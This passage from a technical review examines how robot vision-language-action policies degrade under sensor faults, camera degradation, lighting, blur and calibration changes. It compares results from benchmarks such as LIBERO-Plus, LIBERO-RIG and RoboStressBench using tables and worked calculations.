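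This result does not measure robustness for two of the eight models, NORA and MolmoAct, because they never pass proprioception into the network and the noise could not reach them. X-VLA lost 19.9 points at the strongest noise level. It outputs absolute hand positions instead of small movements, so it depends more on accurate readings of the hand's position. OpenVLA-OFT receives the readings, but they barely changed its actions. On LIBERO-Spatial, its score stayed at its usual 97.0 percent even when the reported pose was entirely wrong. *LIBERO-RIG* concludes that the model locates the arm by vision.

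Adding 2 centimetres of noise to the controller's own readings, rather than to the policy's input, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 47.0 percent because the arm moved to the wrong places. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot would usually affect both the policy and the controller, so testing with noise only in the policy's input understates the fault's effect.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, removed proprioception entirely from a small policy that has about 109 million active parameters and computes its actions in a single step. The policy's success rate fell from 99.6 to 18.2 percent on LIBERO-Object and from 85.2 to 2.0 percent on LIBERO-Long.

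The policy without proprioception matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, so an open-loop test would have missed the problem. To look for the cause, Chen and colleagues took runs that the policy without proprioception had failed and restarted the simulator from moments just before the grasp. The full policy completed the task from there in 94.4 percent of 36 attempts, so the situations were still recoverable, but the policy without proprioception completed it in 5.6 percent. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that proprioceptive readings add little information that the cameras lack, but make it easier to learn a response that still works away from the demonstrated path.

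Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, set proprioception to zero for π0. On a real robot that had to pick up a cup and place it, success fell from 70 to 40 percent. Across the four LIBERO suites it fell only from 94.2 to 90.5 percent. Set beside the frozen readings from *DERAIL*, the results look like this:

| Source | Model | Change to proprioception | Task | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
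| *LIBERO-RIG* | OpenVLA-OFT | 2 cm of noise, policy input only | LIBERO-Spatial | 97.0% → 96.0% |
| *DERAIL* | OpenVLA-OFT | Frozen at first reading | Four LIBERO suites | 97.1% → 41.7% |
| *DERAIL* | π0 | Frozen at first reading | Four LIBERO suites | 94.2% → 7.9% |
| Li and colleagues | π0 | Set to zero | Four LIBERO suites | 94.2% → 90.5% |
| Li and colleagues | π0 | Set to zero | Real cup task | 70% → 40% |
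| Chen and colleagues | Small one-step policy | Removed | LIBERO-Object | 99.6% → 18.2% |

The type of change probably explains much of the spread. Random noise changes at every step and averages out, so a single bad reading does little lasting harm. A frozen reading is wrong in the same way throughout, because the policy keeps receiving the arm's starting position after the arm has moved.

That doesn't fully explain the conflicting results for OpenVLA-OFT. *LIBERO-RIG* also froze the reported pose on LIBERO-Spatial and found no drop in success, while *DERAIL* found that success on the same suite fell to 7.2 percent. The gripper reading may explain the difference. *LIBERO-RIG*'s noise test left it intact, but *DERAIL* may have frozen it along with the pose, in which case it would still have shown an open gripper after the robot had grasped the bowl. The two projects may also have used different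 trained versions of the model. Neither project has tested these explanations.

The effect of losing proprioception also depends on how the policy was trained. A policy trained without proprioception can learn to rely on its cameras, whereas one that suddenly receives zeros has never seen such an input. Chen and colleagues do not state clearly which case they tested, although the close match to demonstrations suggests that they retrained the policy. Their network is also much smaller than the others and may be worse at working out the arm's position from images.

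The task explains at least part of the difference in Li and colleagues' results, since the model family and the change were the same in both. LIBERO's scenes vary little and its side camera never moves, so it is easy to see where the arm is. A real camera gives a noisier picture, and the real arm may need more precise feedback. Li and colleagues tested only one real task, so their results can't show which of these differences matters.

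### When a wrong reading is worse than none

In one experiment, Li and colleagues made the real robot close its gripper before it reached the cup. The joint readings were accurate but matched those of a successful grasp, while the cameras showed the cup still on the table. With proprioception, the robot carried on to the goal with an empty gripper in 46 of 50 trials. With proprioception set to zero, it did so in 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

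Lin and colleagues' image experiments also suggest that a misleading image can be worse than none. Their small policy followed its instruction more often with no image than with an image from the opposite movement. For the same reason, MINT withdraws a predicted picture that no longer agrees with the working camera.

The same problem arises in automated vehicles that combine camera and lidar data, which is called sensor fusion. Many systems convert both kinds of data into a shared map of the road seen from above, and a network uses this map to draw a three-dimensional box around each car or pedestrian. If the lidar fails, the system has to estimate distance from images, which is less accurate. If the cameras fail, it can still measure distance accurately but may confuse a pedestrian with a post.

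A faulty sensor can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away. The camera estimates 22 metres with a typical error of 2 metres, and the lidar has a typical error of 0.1 metres. A standard way to combine two measurements is to weight each by one over its squared error, so the lidar gets a weight of 100 and the camera 0.25.

| Lidar | Combined estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
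| Works and reports 20 m | 20.0 m | almost 0 m |
| Absent | 22.0 m | 2 m |
| Faulty and reports 30 m | 30.0 m | 10 m |

The faulty lidar does the most harm because the system still weights its data as if it were working. A neural network learns how much weight to give each sensor and may detect that the sensors disagree, but it can also give a faulty sensor too much weight if its training data came only from healthy ones. MSC-Bench (2025), a benchmark for driving systems that combine cameras and lidar, therefore applies faults to each sensor alone and to both at once.

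Tests of this kind commonly report two detection metrics from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. Mean average precision (mAP) measures whether the system finds the right objects. For each class, such as cars or pedestrians, it combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. It then averages over classes and over several limits on how far a predicted centre may lie from the true one. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes:

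NDS = (5 × mAP + Q) / 10

Q is the sum of five quality scores, each between 0 and 1, for position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. These scores cover only the objects that the system found. If a sensor fault halves mAP from 0.70 to 0.35 while Q stays at 3.75, NDS falls by only about a quarter, from 0.725 to 0.55. A report that gives only NDS can therefore make a sensor failure look milder than it is. Both metrics come from recorded drives, so neither measures whether the car would have braked for a pedestrian it detected late.

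## How much do poor light, noise and weather degrade performance?

A camera can keep sending frames that are too degraded for the policy to find a mug in them. The effect on the robot's performance depends partly on where in the imaging process the fault occurs, because some faults destroy information that later processing can't restore.

### From light to picture

Faults can enter at every stage of making a camera image. An object reflects part of the light from the sun or a lamp toward the camera. That light passes through the air and the lens to the sensor, where each pixel turns it into charge while the shutter is open. Electronics convert each pixel's charge into a number. Software then adjusts brightness and colour and may compress the image.

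| Stage | Typical fault | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Darkness, or low sun shining into the lens | Detail disappears in shadow or glare |
| Surface | Glass or polished metal | Reflections resemble objects, or the background shows through |
| Air | Fog, rain or dust | Contrast falls, most of all for distant objects |
| Lens | Dirt, water drops or poor focus | Areas blur, and dirt scatters bright light |
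| Exposure | Movement, or too much light | Edges smear, or bright areas turn plain white |
| Electronics | Random variation in the readings | The picture looks grainy |
| Processing | Strong compression | Fine detail turns into blocks |

Dark pictures are noisy partly because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N between pictures. At 10,000 photons, the variation is 100, or 1 percent. In light a hundred times dimmer, the pixel collects 100 photons and the variation is 10, or 10 percent. Brightening the picture in software brightens the noise as well.

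A dark workshop can make camera images blurred as well as noisy, because a camera can collect more light by keeping its shutter open for longer, and anything that moves during the exposure smears. A robot hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 1 millimetre during a 5-millisecond exposure and 1 centimetre during a 50-millisecond exposure.

Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. In a simple model, the share of an object's light that gets through is e<sup>−βd</sup>, where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. If β is 0.02 per metre, 82 percent of the light arrives from a car 10 metres away but only 14 percent from a car 100 metres away. The fog also scatters other light into the lens, which makes the distant car even harder to see.

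### Editing the picture or changing the scene

A tester can edit a finished picture to add a fault, or change the scene or the camera's exposure before taking the picture. Editing is easy and exactly repeatable, and it works on recordings, but it can produce one effect without others that accompany it in reality. For example, halving every pixel value darkens the picture and shrinks its noise in proportion, whereas halving the light in the room raises the relative noise from the random arrival of photons by about 41 percent. Automatic exposure may then compensate for the darkness and add motion blur. A fog filter that ignores distance whitens a near car as much as a far one, unlike real fog.

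Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, argue that common digital edits only partly represent what a robot's camera meets. They start from the rendering equation of computer graphics, which gives the light that leaves a point on a surface toward the camera:

L<sub>o</sub> = ∫ f<sub>r</sub> · L<sub>i</sub> · max(0, cos θ) dω

Here L<sub>i</sub> is the light arriving from one direction, f<sub>r</sub> is the fraction that the material sends toward the camera, and θ is the angle between the arriving light and a line perpendicular to the surface. The integral adds up the contributions from all directions. The result depends on material, lighting, viewpoint and geometry, and Wu and colleagues classify visual difficulties by these four factors. The equation describes light only until it reaches the camera, so it leaves out the effects of the lens, the exposure and the electronics.

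### ImageNet-C and its five severity levels

Most current tests descend from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created for image classifiers. They edited the test pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
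- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital changes: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. For corruption c, let E<sub>s,c</sub> be a network's error rate at severity s. The corruption error divides the network's total by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

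CE<sub>c</sub> = (E<sub>1,c</sub> + … + E<sub>5,c</sub>) / (E<sub>1,c</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup> + … + E<sub>5,c</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup>)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

A network can have a low mCE and still lose a lot of accuracy to corruption. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 45 percent of clean pictures and 78 percent of foggy ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24 and 57 percent. The newer network's corruption error is 57/78, or 0.73, yet fog added 33 percentage points of error to both. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, therefore also defines a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. In this example it is 33/33,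 or 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that this relative robustness had hardly changed from AlexNet to the later ResNet networks, although the later ones classified better. In the earlier version, they also ask researchers not to train on any of the 75 test corruptions, since the benchmark should measure how networks handle unfamiliar ones.

In 2021 and 2022, researchers extended such tests from single pictures to closed-loop runs with simulated navigation robots.

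### LIBERO-Plus: ten policies and seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus in 2025 and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its seven factors include both changes to the simulated scene and edits to the finished picture. The light factor changes the colour and direction of the scene's light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. The sensor noise factor edits the picture with motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur or fog, but despite its name it includes no electronic noise.

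The table shows success rates in percent. One variant of OpenVLA-OFT has no wrist camera, and another was trained on all four LIBERO suites together. The last row shows the average drop, in percentage points, from each model's clean success rate.

| Model | Clean | Light | Blur and fog | Background | Object layout | Instruction | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
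| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 92.5 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 97.6 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
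| NORA | 87.9 | 31.0 | 17.6 | 50.5 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 4.0 | 41.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 73.8 | 90.4 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| Average drop | | 29.6 | 39.8 | 23.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 |

Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. Blur and fog came next, with losses that averaged about 40 points and ranged from 10 to 70.

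Losses from changes in light also varied widely around the average. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which use only a third-person camera, lost between 50 and 72 points, while several other models lost 15 or fewer. In a closer comparison, between two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the version with a wrist camera lost 11 points and the version without one lost 27. The corresponding losses for blur and fog were 20 and 44 points.

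Fei and colleagues attribute this to the wrist camera's close view of the object, which they think changes little when the room's lighting changes. To test this, they blacked out only the third-person image, and three models still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of their tasks. The wrist view alone is therefore often enough to complete a task, but the experiment doesn't show that lighting leaves that view unaffected, which would require changing the light for one camera at a time.

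Rewording the instructions caused only small drops, partly because some tasks depend little on the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on LIBERO-Object with no instruction at all. Adding objects to the table lowered several models' performance only slightly, but moving the target object lowered it much more.

### Two faults at once

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of perturbations, in 2,000 trials per condition. If light and blur acted independently, each would remove the same share of successes whether or not the other was present:

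expected joint success = clean × (light / clean) × (blur / clean)

The model's success rate was 97.1 percent in clean conditions, 82.1 percent with changed light, and 71.5 percent with blur or fog. If the two effects were independent, the rate with both would be 60.5 percent, but the measured rate was 54.0 percent.

| Pair | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Light, with blur or fog | 60.5% | 54.0% |
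| Light and camera viewpoint | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Background, with blur or fog | 63.1% | 51.1% |

Fei and colleagues report an interaction of this kind for all 15 pairs. The p-value is below 0.05 for 12 of them, and the three exceptions all involve light. For light with blur or fog, the p-value is 0.033, which is weak evidence when one experiment makes 15 comparisons. Still, the measured rates are low enough to matter in practice. A policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time in dim light and 70 percent with a blurred lens may succeed only half the time when both occur.

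### Training on perturbed scenes

Fei and colleagues then replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes, kept the runs that still succeeded, and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 of them. The model's total success rate on LIBERO-Plus was 79.5 percent, up from 67.9 percent for the jointly trained version. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent under changed camera viewpoints, and from 78.6 to 89.3 percent under blur and fog. Success under changed light was already 92.7 percent and rose by only 2.2 points.

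The new training data contained no altered starting poses, and success on those rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. For the other factors, the training scenes had the same kinds of change as the test scenes but at different settings. Camera angles, for example, differed by 5 degrees. The gains therefore show that a policy can learn to handle familiar kinds of perturbation at new settings. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar fault, which ImageNet-C's rule against training on the test corruptions was meant to measure. Fei and colleagues also did not compare the result with a policy given the same amount of extra training in unaltered scenes.

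### Newer policies on the same tasks

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six newer released policies on LIBERO-Plus. "Industrial" in the name refers to the companies that released several of the models, and all the tasks are simulated LIBERO tasks. Each policy attempted the 10,030 perturbed tasks three times, with a different random seed each time. The average in the last column covers six factors and leaves out changes to the instruction.

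| Model | Clean | Light | Blur and fog | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose | Average under perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 87.1% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 85.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 98.5% | 90.2% | 72.7% | 52.6% | 80.5% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 93.7% | 79.3% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9% | 94.9% | 84.4% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 75.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 94.5% | 86.8% | 40.2% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
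| Fast-WAM | 96.6% | 94.2% | 67.2% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| Average | 97.4% | 95.4% | 82.5% | 58.3% | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Changed lighting lowered these policies' scores by about 2 points on average, and blur and fog lowered them by about 15. On the same set of tasks, the ten older models averaged 67 percent under changed lighting and 49 percent under blur and fog. Some of the older models lacked a wrist camera, so newer models being better doesn't explain the whole difference.

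Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks' visual processing compensates for changes in appearance, whereas moving the camera or arm changes which movement is correct for a given image. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it separately. They describe the "robot" factor as a change of appearance or embodiment, but the LIBERO-Plus tasks change the arm's starting joint angles.

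Of the six models, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest clean score but fell to fifth place under perturbation. π0.5 had the lowest clean score and was the most robust. The rank correlation between clean and perturbed success was −0.37. Six models are too few to establish a negative relation, but the results show that a high clean score doesn't guarantee robustness.

Wang and colleagues consider only the runs of π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and Fast-WAM close enough to the official procedures for strict comparison, and the result for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has not yet been verified. Those three models still show the same pattern. GR00T N1.7 had the best clean score of the three, but π0.5 scored 10 points higher than it under perturbation. Fast-WAM and π0.5 were almost equal on clean tasks but differed by nearly 15 points under perturbation.

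### Questions about difficult scenes

RoboStressBench contains about 7,200 questions on scenes that a robot might face. Some ask a vision-language model to choose an answer, and others ask it to point to an object or a free place. Wu and colleagues collected naturally difficult photographs and edited others to make them difficult. They divide the difficulties into 16 types:

- material: dark surfaces, low contrast with the background, busy patterns, transparency and mirror-like reflections
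- viewpoint: unusual angles, objects cut off by the frame and very small objects
- lighting: overexposure and underexposure, each affecting either the whole picture or part of it
- geometry: hidden objects, bent or folded objects, stacks and clutter.

The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answered 58.1 percent of the questions correctly. It scored between 55 and 71 percent on the four lighting types, 45 percent on mirror-like reflections and 27 percent on stacked objects. Each type has its own pictures and questions, so these figures don't prove that stacking does more harm than darkness. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2 percent overall, but every model had to answer within 64 tokens, which may disadvantage models that reason at length.

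A paired comparison gives better evidence of cause. Wu and colleagues asked the same questions about the same scenes before and after editing.

| Model family | Before | After | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 62% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 99% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 94% |

InternVL3.5's almost perfect retention does not show that it is robust, because it already failed nine questions in ten on the original pictures and its score had little room to fall. The comparison also combines different kinds of difficulty, so it does not isolate the effect of light.

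Difficult geometry mostly reduced performance on pointing and spatial questions, while poor lighting affected some models more when they had to judge an object's state. A robot in a dim kitchen may therefore be able to find a cupboard but not judge whether its door is open.

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the images with a method called StressDART. A model identifies the main difficulty, an image editor tries to correct it, and the model then answers using both the original and edited images. Accuracy rose from 43.2 to 49.0 percent. This repair is risky for a robot because an editor can't recover light that never reached the sensor. It has to fill in plausible detail, and an invented edge could send a gripper to the wrong place.

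### Do the same distortions affect people and robots?

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI*, tested whether a person can judge by eye if a camera picture is good enough for a robot. They applied 30 distortions to 1,230 pictures, at five levels matched to human perception. They then ran 15 vision-language models and 15 vision-language-action (VLA) models on the pictures, and compared each model's outputs on the distorted versions with its outputs on the originals.

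This open-loop score measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that ignored its camera would score perfectly. The results differ from human judgement in several ways. "Maximum" brightening and darkening changed the VLA models' actions more as the level rose, while "mean" brightening and darkening hardly changed them at any level. Whether a policy seems robust to brightness can therefore depend on how the tester changes the brightness. Distortion affected the hand's predicted rotation most and the opening of the gripper least.

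Agreement between models was also low. For VLA models, the average rank correlation between two models' scores was about 0.25, whereas human ratings usually correlate above 0.6. A list of distortions that are harmless to one policy is therefore a poor guide to which ones are harmless to another.

Li and colleagues then ran 1,500 tests on a real UR5 robot arm, covering five VLA models, ten simple tasks and all 30 distortions. A success scored 100, a failure lost points for each centimetre of error, and an emergency stop scored zero. Across the distortion types, the real results had a rank correlation of 0.671 with scores for the actions the VLA models predicted from recorded pictures, and 0.448 with scores for the vision-language models' written answers. The predicted actions were the better guide to real performance, but neither set of scores could replace physical testing.

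*Embodied Image Quality Assessment for Robotic Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a real robot arm. Darkening and compression hurt the robot more, while noise and missing blocks had little effect on it but greatly disturbed human viewers. Both projects suggest that darkness matters more to robots than its effect on people would lead us to expect. They conflict on compression, which Li and colleagues list among the distortions that disturb people but not machines. Differences in models, tasks and compression strengths may explain the conflict.

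### When a mild test makes a system look robust

Recent policies tolerate moderate lighting changes in simulation with almost no loss of performance. This doesn't show that they can work in the dark, because the changes in LIBERO-Plus alter colour, direction, highlights and shadows but don't reproduce the electronic noise and long exposures of a real camera in a dim room. The effect of blur and fog is better established. They lower the performance of recent policies by about 15 points, though that figure depends on the mix of severities.

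An average over severities can hide a sudden drop in performance. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95, 95, 94, 60 and 10 percent of trials at five increasing levels of darkness. The average is 71 percent, which describes none of the levels well. If the tester stops at level three, the average is 95 percent and the policy looks safe.

Severity levels also mean different things in different studies. Li and colleagues set theirs by human vision and concluded that this is insufficient for robots. Fei and colleagues graded each LIBERO-Plus task by how many of four policies had solved it, from level one (all four) to level five (none). Those four policies must therefore score 100 percent on level one and zero on level five, so the grading partly accounts for the drop in their scores. The levels are more informative for a new policy, but they still don't correspond to a particular brightness or exposure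 time.

The way tasks are selected also changes their difficulty. Fei and colleagues began with 2,000 candidate tasks per factor, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and balanced the subtypes. This left 1,142 light tasks. All ten models scored higher on light in the final set than in the earlier analysis, even though removing easy tasks would tend to lower scores. The balancing probably removed some of the harder lighting changes, in which case the final scores somewhat overstate how well the models handle changes in light.

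The evidence on weather is the weakest. These robot-arm tests simulated it only by adding a fog filter to an indoor scene, and DriveBench added weather effects to recorded road scenes and asked written questions about them. Neither measures whether a vehicle slows down when its view gets worse, although Tesla cars have crashed in glare and airborne dust.

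## What happens when the hardware or surroundings differ from training?

A robot's hardware and surroundings change in ordinary use. Someone knocks the camera, bolts the arm to another bench, or fills a mug that used to be empty. A moved camera or a lower table alters the images the policy receives, which gives it some evidence of the change. A calibration error, a weak motor, a heavier object or a slippery surface may not affect the images until the arm has moved to the wrong place.

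### Eleven changes to one robot

*LIBERO-RIG*, from October 2026, covers both kinds of change on the simulated LIBERO arm. It changes one of 11 properties of the robot's set-up at a time, at five severity levels, and keeps the tasks, objects and starting states the same. Nine models each attempted 500 trials per combination of change, level and task suite, for a total of 881,500 trials. LingBot-VA was tested only on the LIBERO-Long suite, so the pooled results cover the other eight models.

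Those eight completed 93.2 percent of undisturbed trials. Their success rate fell to 91.4 percent at level one, 84.5 at level two, 76.7 at level three, 59.1 at level four and 50.9 at level five. The table lists the changes from most to least damaging at level three.

| Change | Visible in the image? | Level one to level five | Success at level three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved around the workspace | Yes | 5 to 50 degrees of arc | 44.8% |
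| Camera turned in place | Yes | 2 to 25 degrees | 59.6% |
| Robot base shifted and turned | Yes | 1 cm and 2 degrees to 15 cm and 25 degrees | 69.2% |
| Direction of every command rotated | No | 2 to 25 degrees | 75.2% |
| Different camera lens | Yes | field of view 2 to 18 degrees wider or narrower | 77.7% |
| Different control rate | No | 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered | Yes | 1 to 10 cm | 84.6% |
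| Gripper pads worn or too large | Only close up | 5 to 25 percent | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | Yes | 1 degree and 2 mm to 15 degrees and 30 mm | 89.0% |
| Commands executed too strongly or weakly | No | 5 to 50 percent | 90.8% |
| Noise in proprioception | No | 2 to 50 mm | 93.1% |

Geometry partly explains the losses from camera changes. If a camera 1 metre from a cup turns by 5 degrees, the cup appears in the image where an object 9 centimetres to one side used to appear. A policy that learned to convert image positions directly into movements will then reach for the wrong place.

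The order changes at higher levels. At level four, changing the control rate did the most harm, with 15.3 percent success, because that level runs the controller at a quarter of its usual rate. At level five, rotated commands did the most harm (27.9 percent success), followed by a moved camera (30.6 percent) and a turned one (30.7 percent). The ranking also depends on the size of each change the researchers chose. Moving a camera by 20 degrees and raising a table by 4 centimetres can't be compared on a common scale, and the levels aren't based on measurements of how much real robots drift.

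### How the models differ

The next table gives success rates for the visible changes, averaged over the five levels. *LIBERO-RIG* reports clean success of 93 to 98 percent in its conclusion, but its measurements for π0, MolmoAct and NORA are below that range. OFT-Plus is the version of OpenVLA-OFT that the LIBERO-Plus researchers trained on altered scenes.

| Model | Clean | Camera moved | Camera turned | Lens | Base | Table height | Wrist camera | Gripper pads |
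|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 92.9% | 78.3% | 92.2% | 67.4% | 88.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 77.4% | 80.1% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 78.7% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 60.8% | 78.5% | 72.3% | 87.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 59.0% | 70.1% | 87.4% | 58.9% | 80.3% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| π0 | 91.9% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 77.3% | 61.6% | 86.4% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
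| X-VLA | 97.6% | 29.5% | 32.9% | 65.8% | 85.9% | 55.5% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| MolmoAct | 84.5% | 21.5% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 57.9% | 72.9% | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| NORA | 83.8% | 11.6% | 24.9% | 33.4% | 51.7% | 57.8% | 84.0% | 74.5% |
| LingBot-VA (LIBERO-Long only) | 95.0% | 40.8% | 55.3% | 75.4% | 84.2% | not tested | 70.9% | 82.4% |

The invisible changes give a different order. The last column averages all 11 changes, including noise in proprioception.

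| Model | Commands rotated | Commands too strong or weak | Control rate | Average of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.1% | 93.2% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Cosmos Policy | 78.1% | 87.6% | 41.9% | 80.8% |
| OFT-Plus | 66.3% | 91.1% | 65.3% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.3% | 91.0% | 66.1% | 76.1% |
| π0 | 65.2% | 88.1% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| X-VLA | 96.8% | 96.8% | 55.7% | 71.0% |
| MolmoAct | 50.7% | 75.9% | 50.0% | 59.5% |
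| NORA | 46.0% | 77.1% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LingBot-VA (LIBERO-Long only) | 76.4% | 83.4% | 31.8% | 69.7% |

π0.5 has the best average but a clear weakness. When the wrist camera was twisted by 15 degrees and shifted by 3 centimetres, its success fell to about 19 percent. This fits the finding of Jiang and colleagues that π0.5 lost more from a missing wrist camera than from missing third-person cameras. NORA lost nothing when the wrist camera moved, but only because it doesn't use one. X-VLA had the highest clean score and coped almost perfectly with rotated commands, yet completed less than a third of the trials with a moved camera. Someone choosing a model for a workshop where people often bump into the camera stand would learn little from the average.

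At level three, all eight models also scored 5 to 18 points lower on LIBERO-Long than on the other three suites. An error has more chances to affect the result of a longer task, but some models score lower on LIBERO-Long even without a perturbation.

### Why training on altered images did not help with calibration faults

OFT-Plus and OpenVLA-OFT have the same architecture, so comparing them gives a fair idea of the extra training's effect. OFT-Plus scored 20 points higher when the camera was moved, 17 when it was turned and 5 when its lens was changed. On every other change, including rotated commands, the two models were within 2 points of each other. The extra training didn't help with changes to the wrist camera, because its data varied only the third-person camera.

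The reason is that the two faults require different responses. Suppose a cup stands straight ahead of the robot's hand. If someone moves the camera, the picture changes but the correct command is still "straight ahead". Training on altered images teaches the robot to make the same movement in response to different pictures. If a calibration fault instead rotates every command by 10 degrees, the picture stays the same but the robot has to aim 10 degrees to the other side to reach the cup. Altered images contain no examples of this correction, however many are used.

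The first image is identical with and without this fault, so a policy that reads only the current observation can't choose a different first command, whatever its training. It can respond only once the robot's hand has visibly left the intended path.

### Relative and absolute commands

Most of the nine models send relative commands, such as "move 2.5 centimetres forward". X-VLA instead sends the absolute position and orientation that the hand should reach. This may explain why its performance hardly dropped when commands were rotated.

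Suppose a robot's hand has to travel 20 centimetres straight ahead in eight steps, and a fault rotates every movement by 10 degrees, as at level three. For simplicity, assume the arm completes each movement before the next command and the policy computes all eight commands in one chunk.

With relative commands, each step moves the hand 2.5 centimetres in the wrong direction, which adds 2 × 2.5 × sin 5°, or 0.44 centimetres, to its position error. The later commands were fixed in advance and don't correct for this, so the error reaches 3.5 centimetres after eight steps.

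With absolute commands, the controller measures the hand's position and calculates the movement needed to reach the next target. The fault rotates this movement too, but the movement includes whatever the last step missed. The old error therefore shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, and only the newest error remains large.

| | Error after step 1 | After step 4 | After step 8 | After repeating the last target once |
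|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative commands | 0.44 cm | 1.7 cm | 3.5 cm | not applicable |
| Absolute commands | 0.44 cm | 0.44 cm | 0.44 cm | 0.08 cm |

A policy with relative commands can still correct the 3.5-centimetre error when it receives a new image. In the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 78.5 percent with 10 degrees of rotation, and X-VLA had 97.1 percent. At 25 degrees on LIBERO-Long, their success rates were 10.0 and 96.4 percent, respectively.

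*LIBERO-RIG* offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and chunk length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of absolute commands. Absolute commands didn't help with moved cameras, and they don't explain why X-VLA performed so much better with a shifted base than with a different table height.

### A controller that runs at the wrong rate

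The LIBERO policies learned to control an arm that takes 20 commands a second. Running the same policies at 5 commands a second was one of the most destructive changes in the benchmark, even though the objects in LIBERO don't move on their own.

The arm doesn't complete a command before the next one arrives. At 20 Hz, it covers about 17 percent of the requested distance, so the policy learned to request large movements. At 5 Hz, the arm has four times as long and covers about 64 percent, so it overshoots. Replaying one chunk of eight OpenVLA-OFT commands moved the hand 4.8 centimetres at 20 Hz and 17.4 centimetres at 5 Hz. This example illustrates the mechanism, but one chunk from one task doesn't establish the typical size of the effect.

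OpenVLA-OFT's eight-step chunk also lasts 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4. To separate the causes, the researchers gave the models either more time to finish or more frequent new observations. The table shows each model's retention at 5 Hz relative to its own clean runs from the same starting states, with ten trials per task.

| Test at 5 Hz | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 9.9% | 50.0% |
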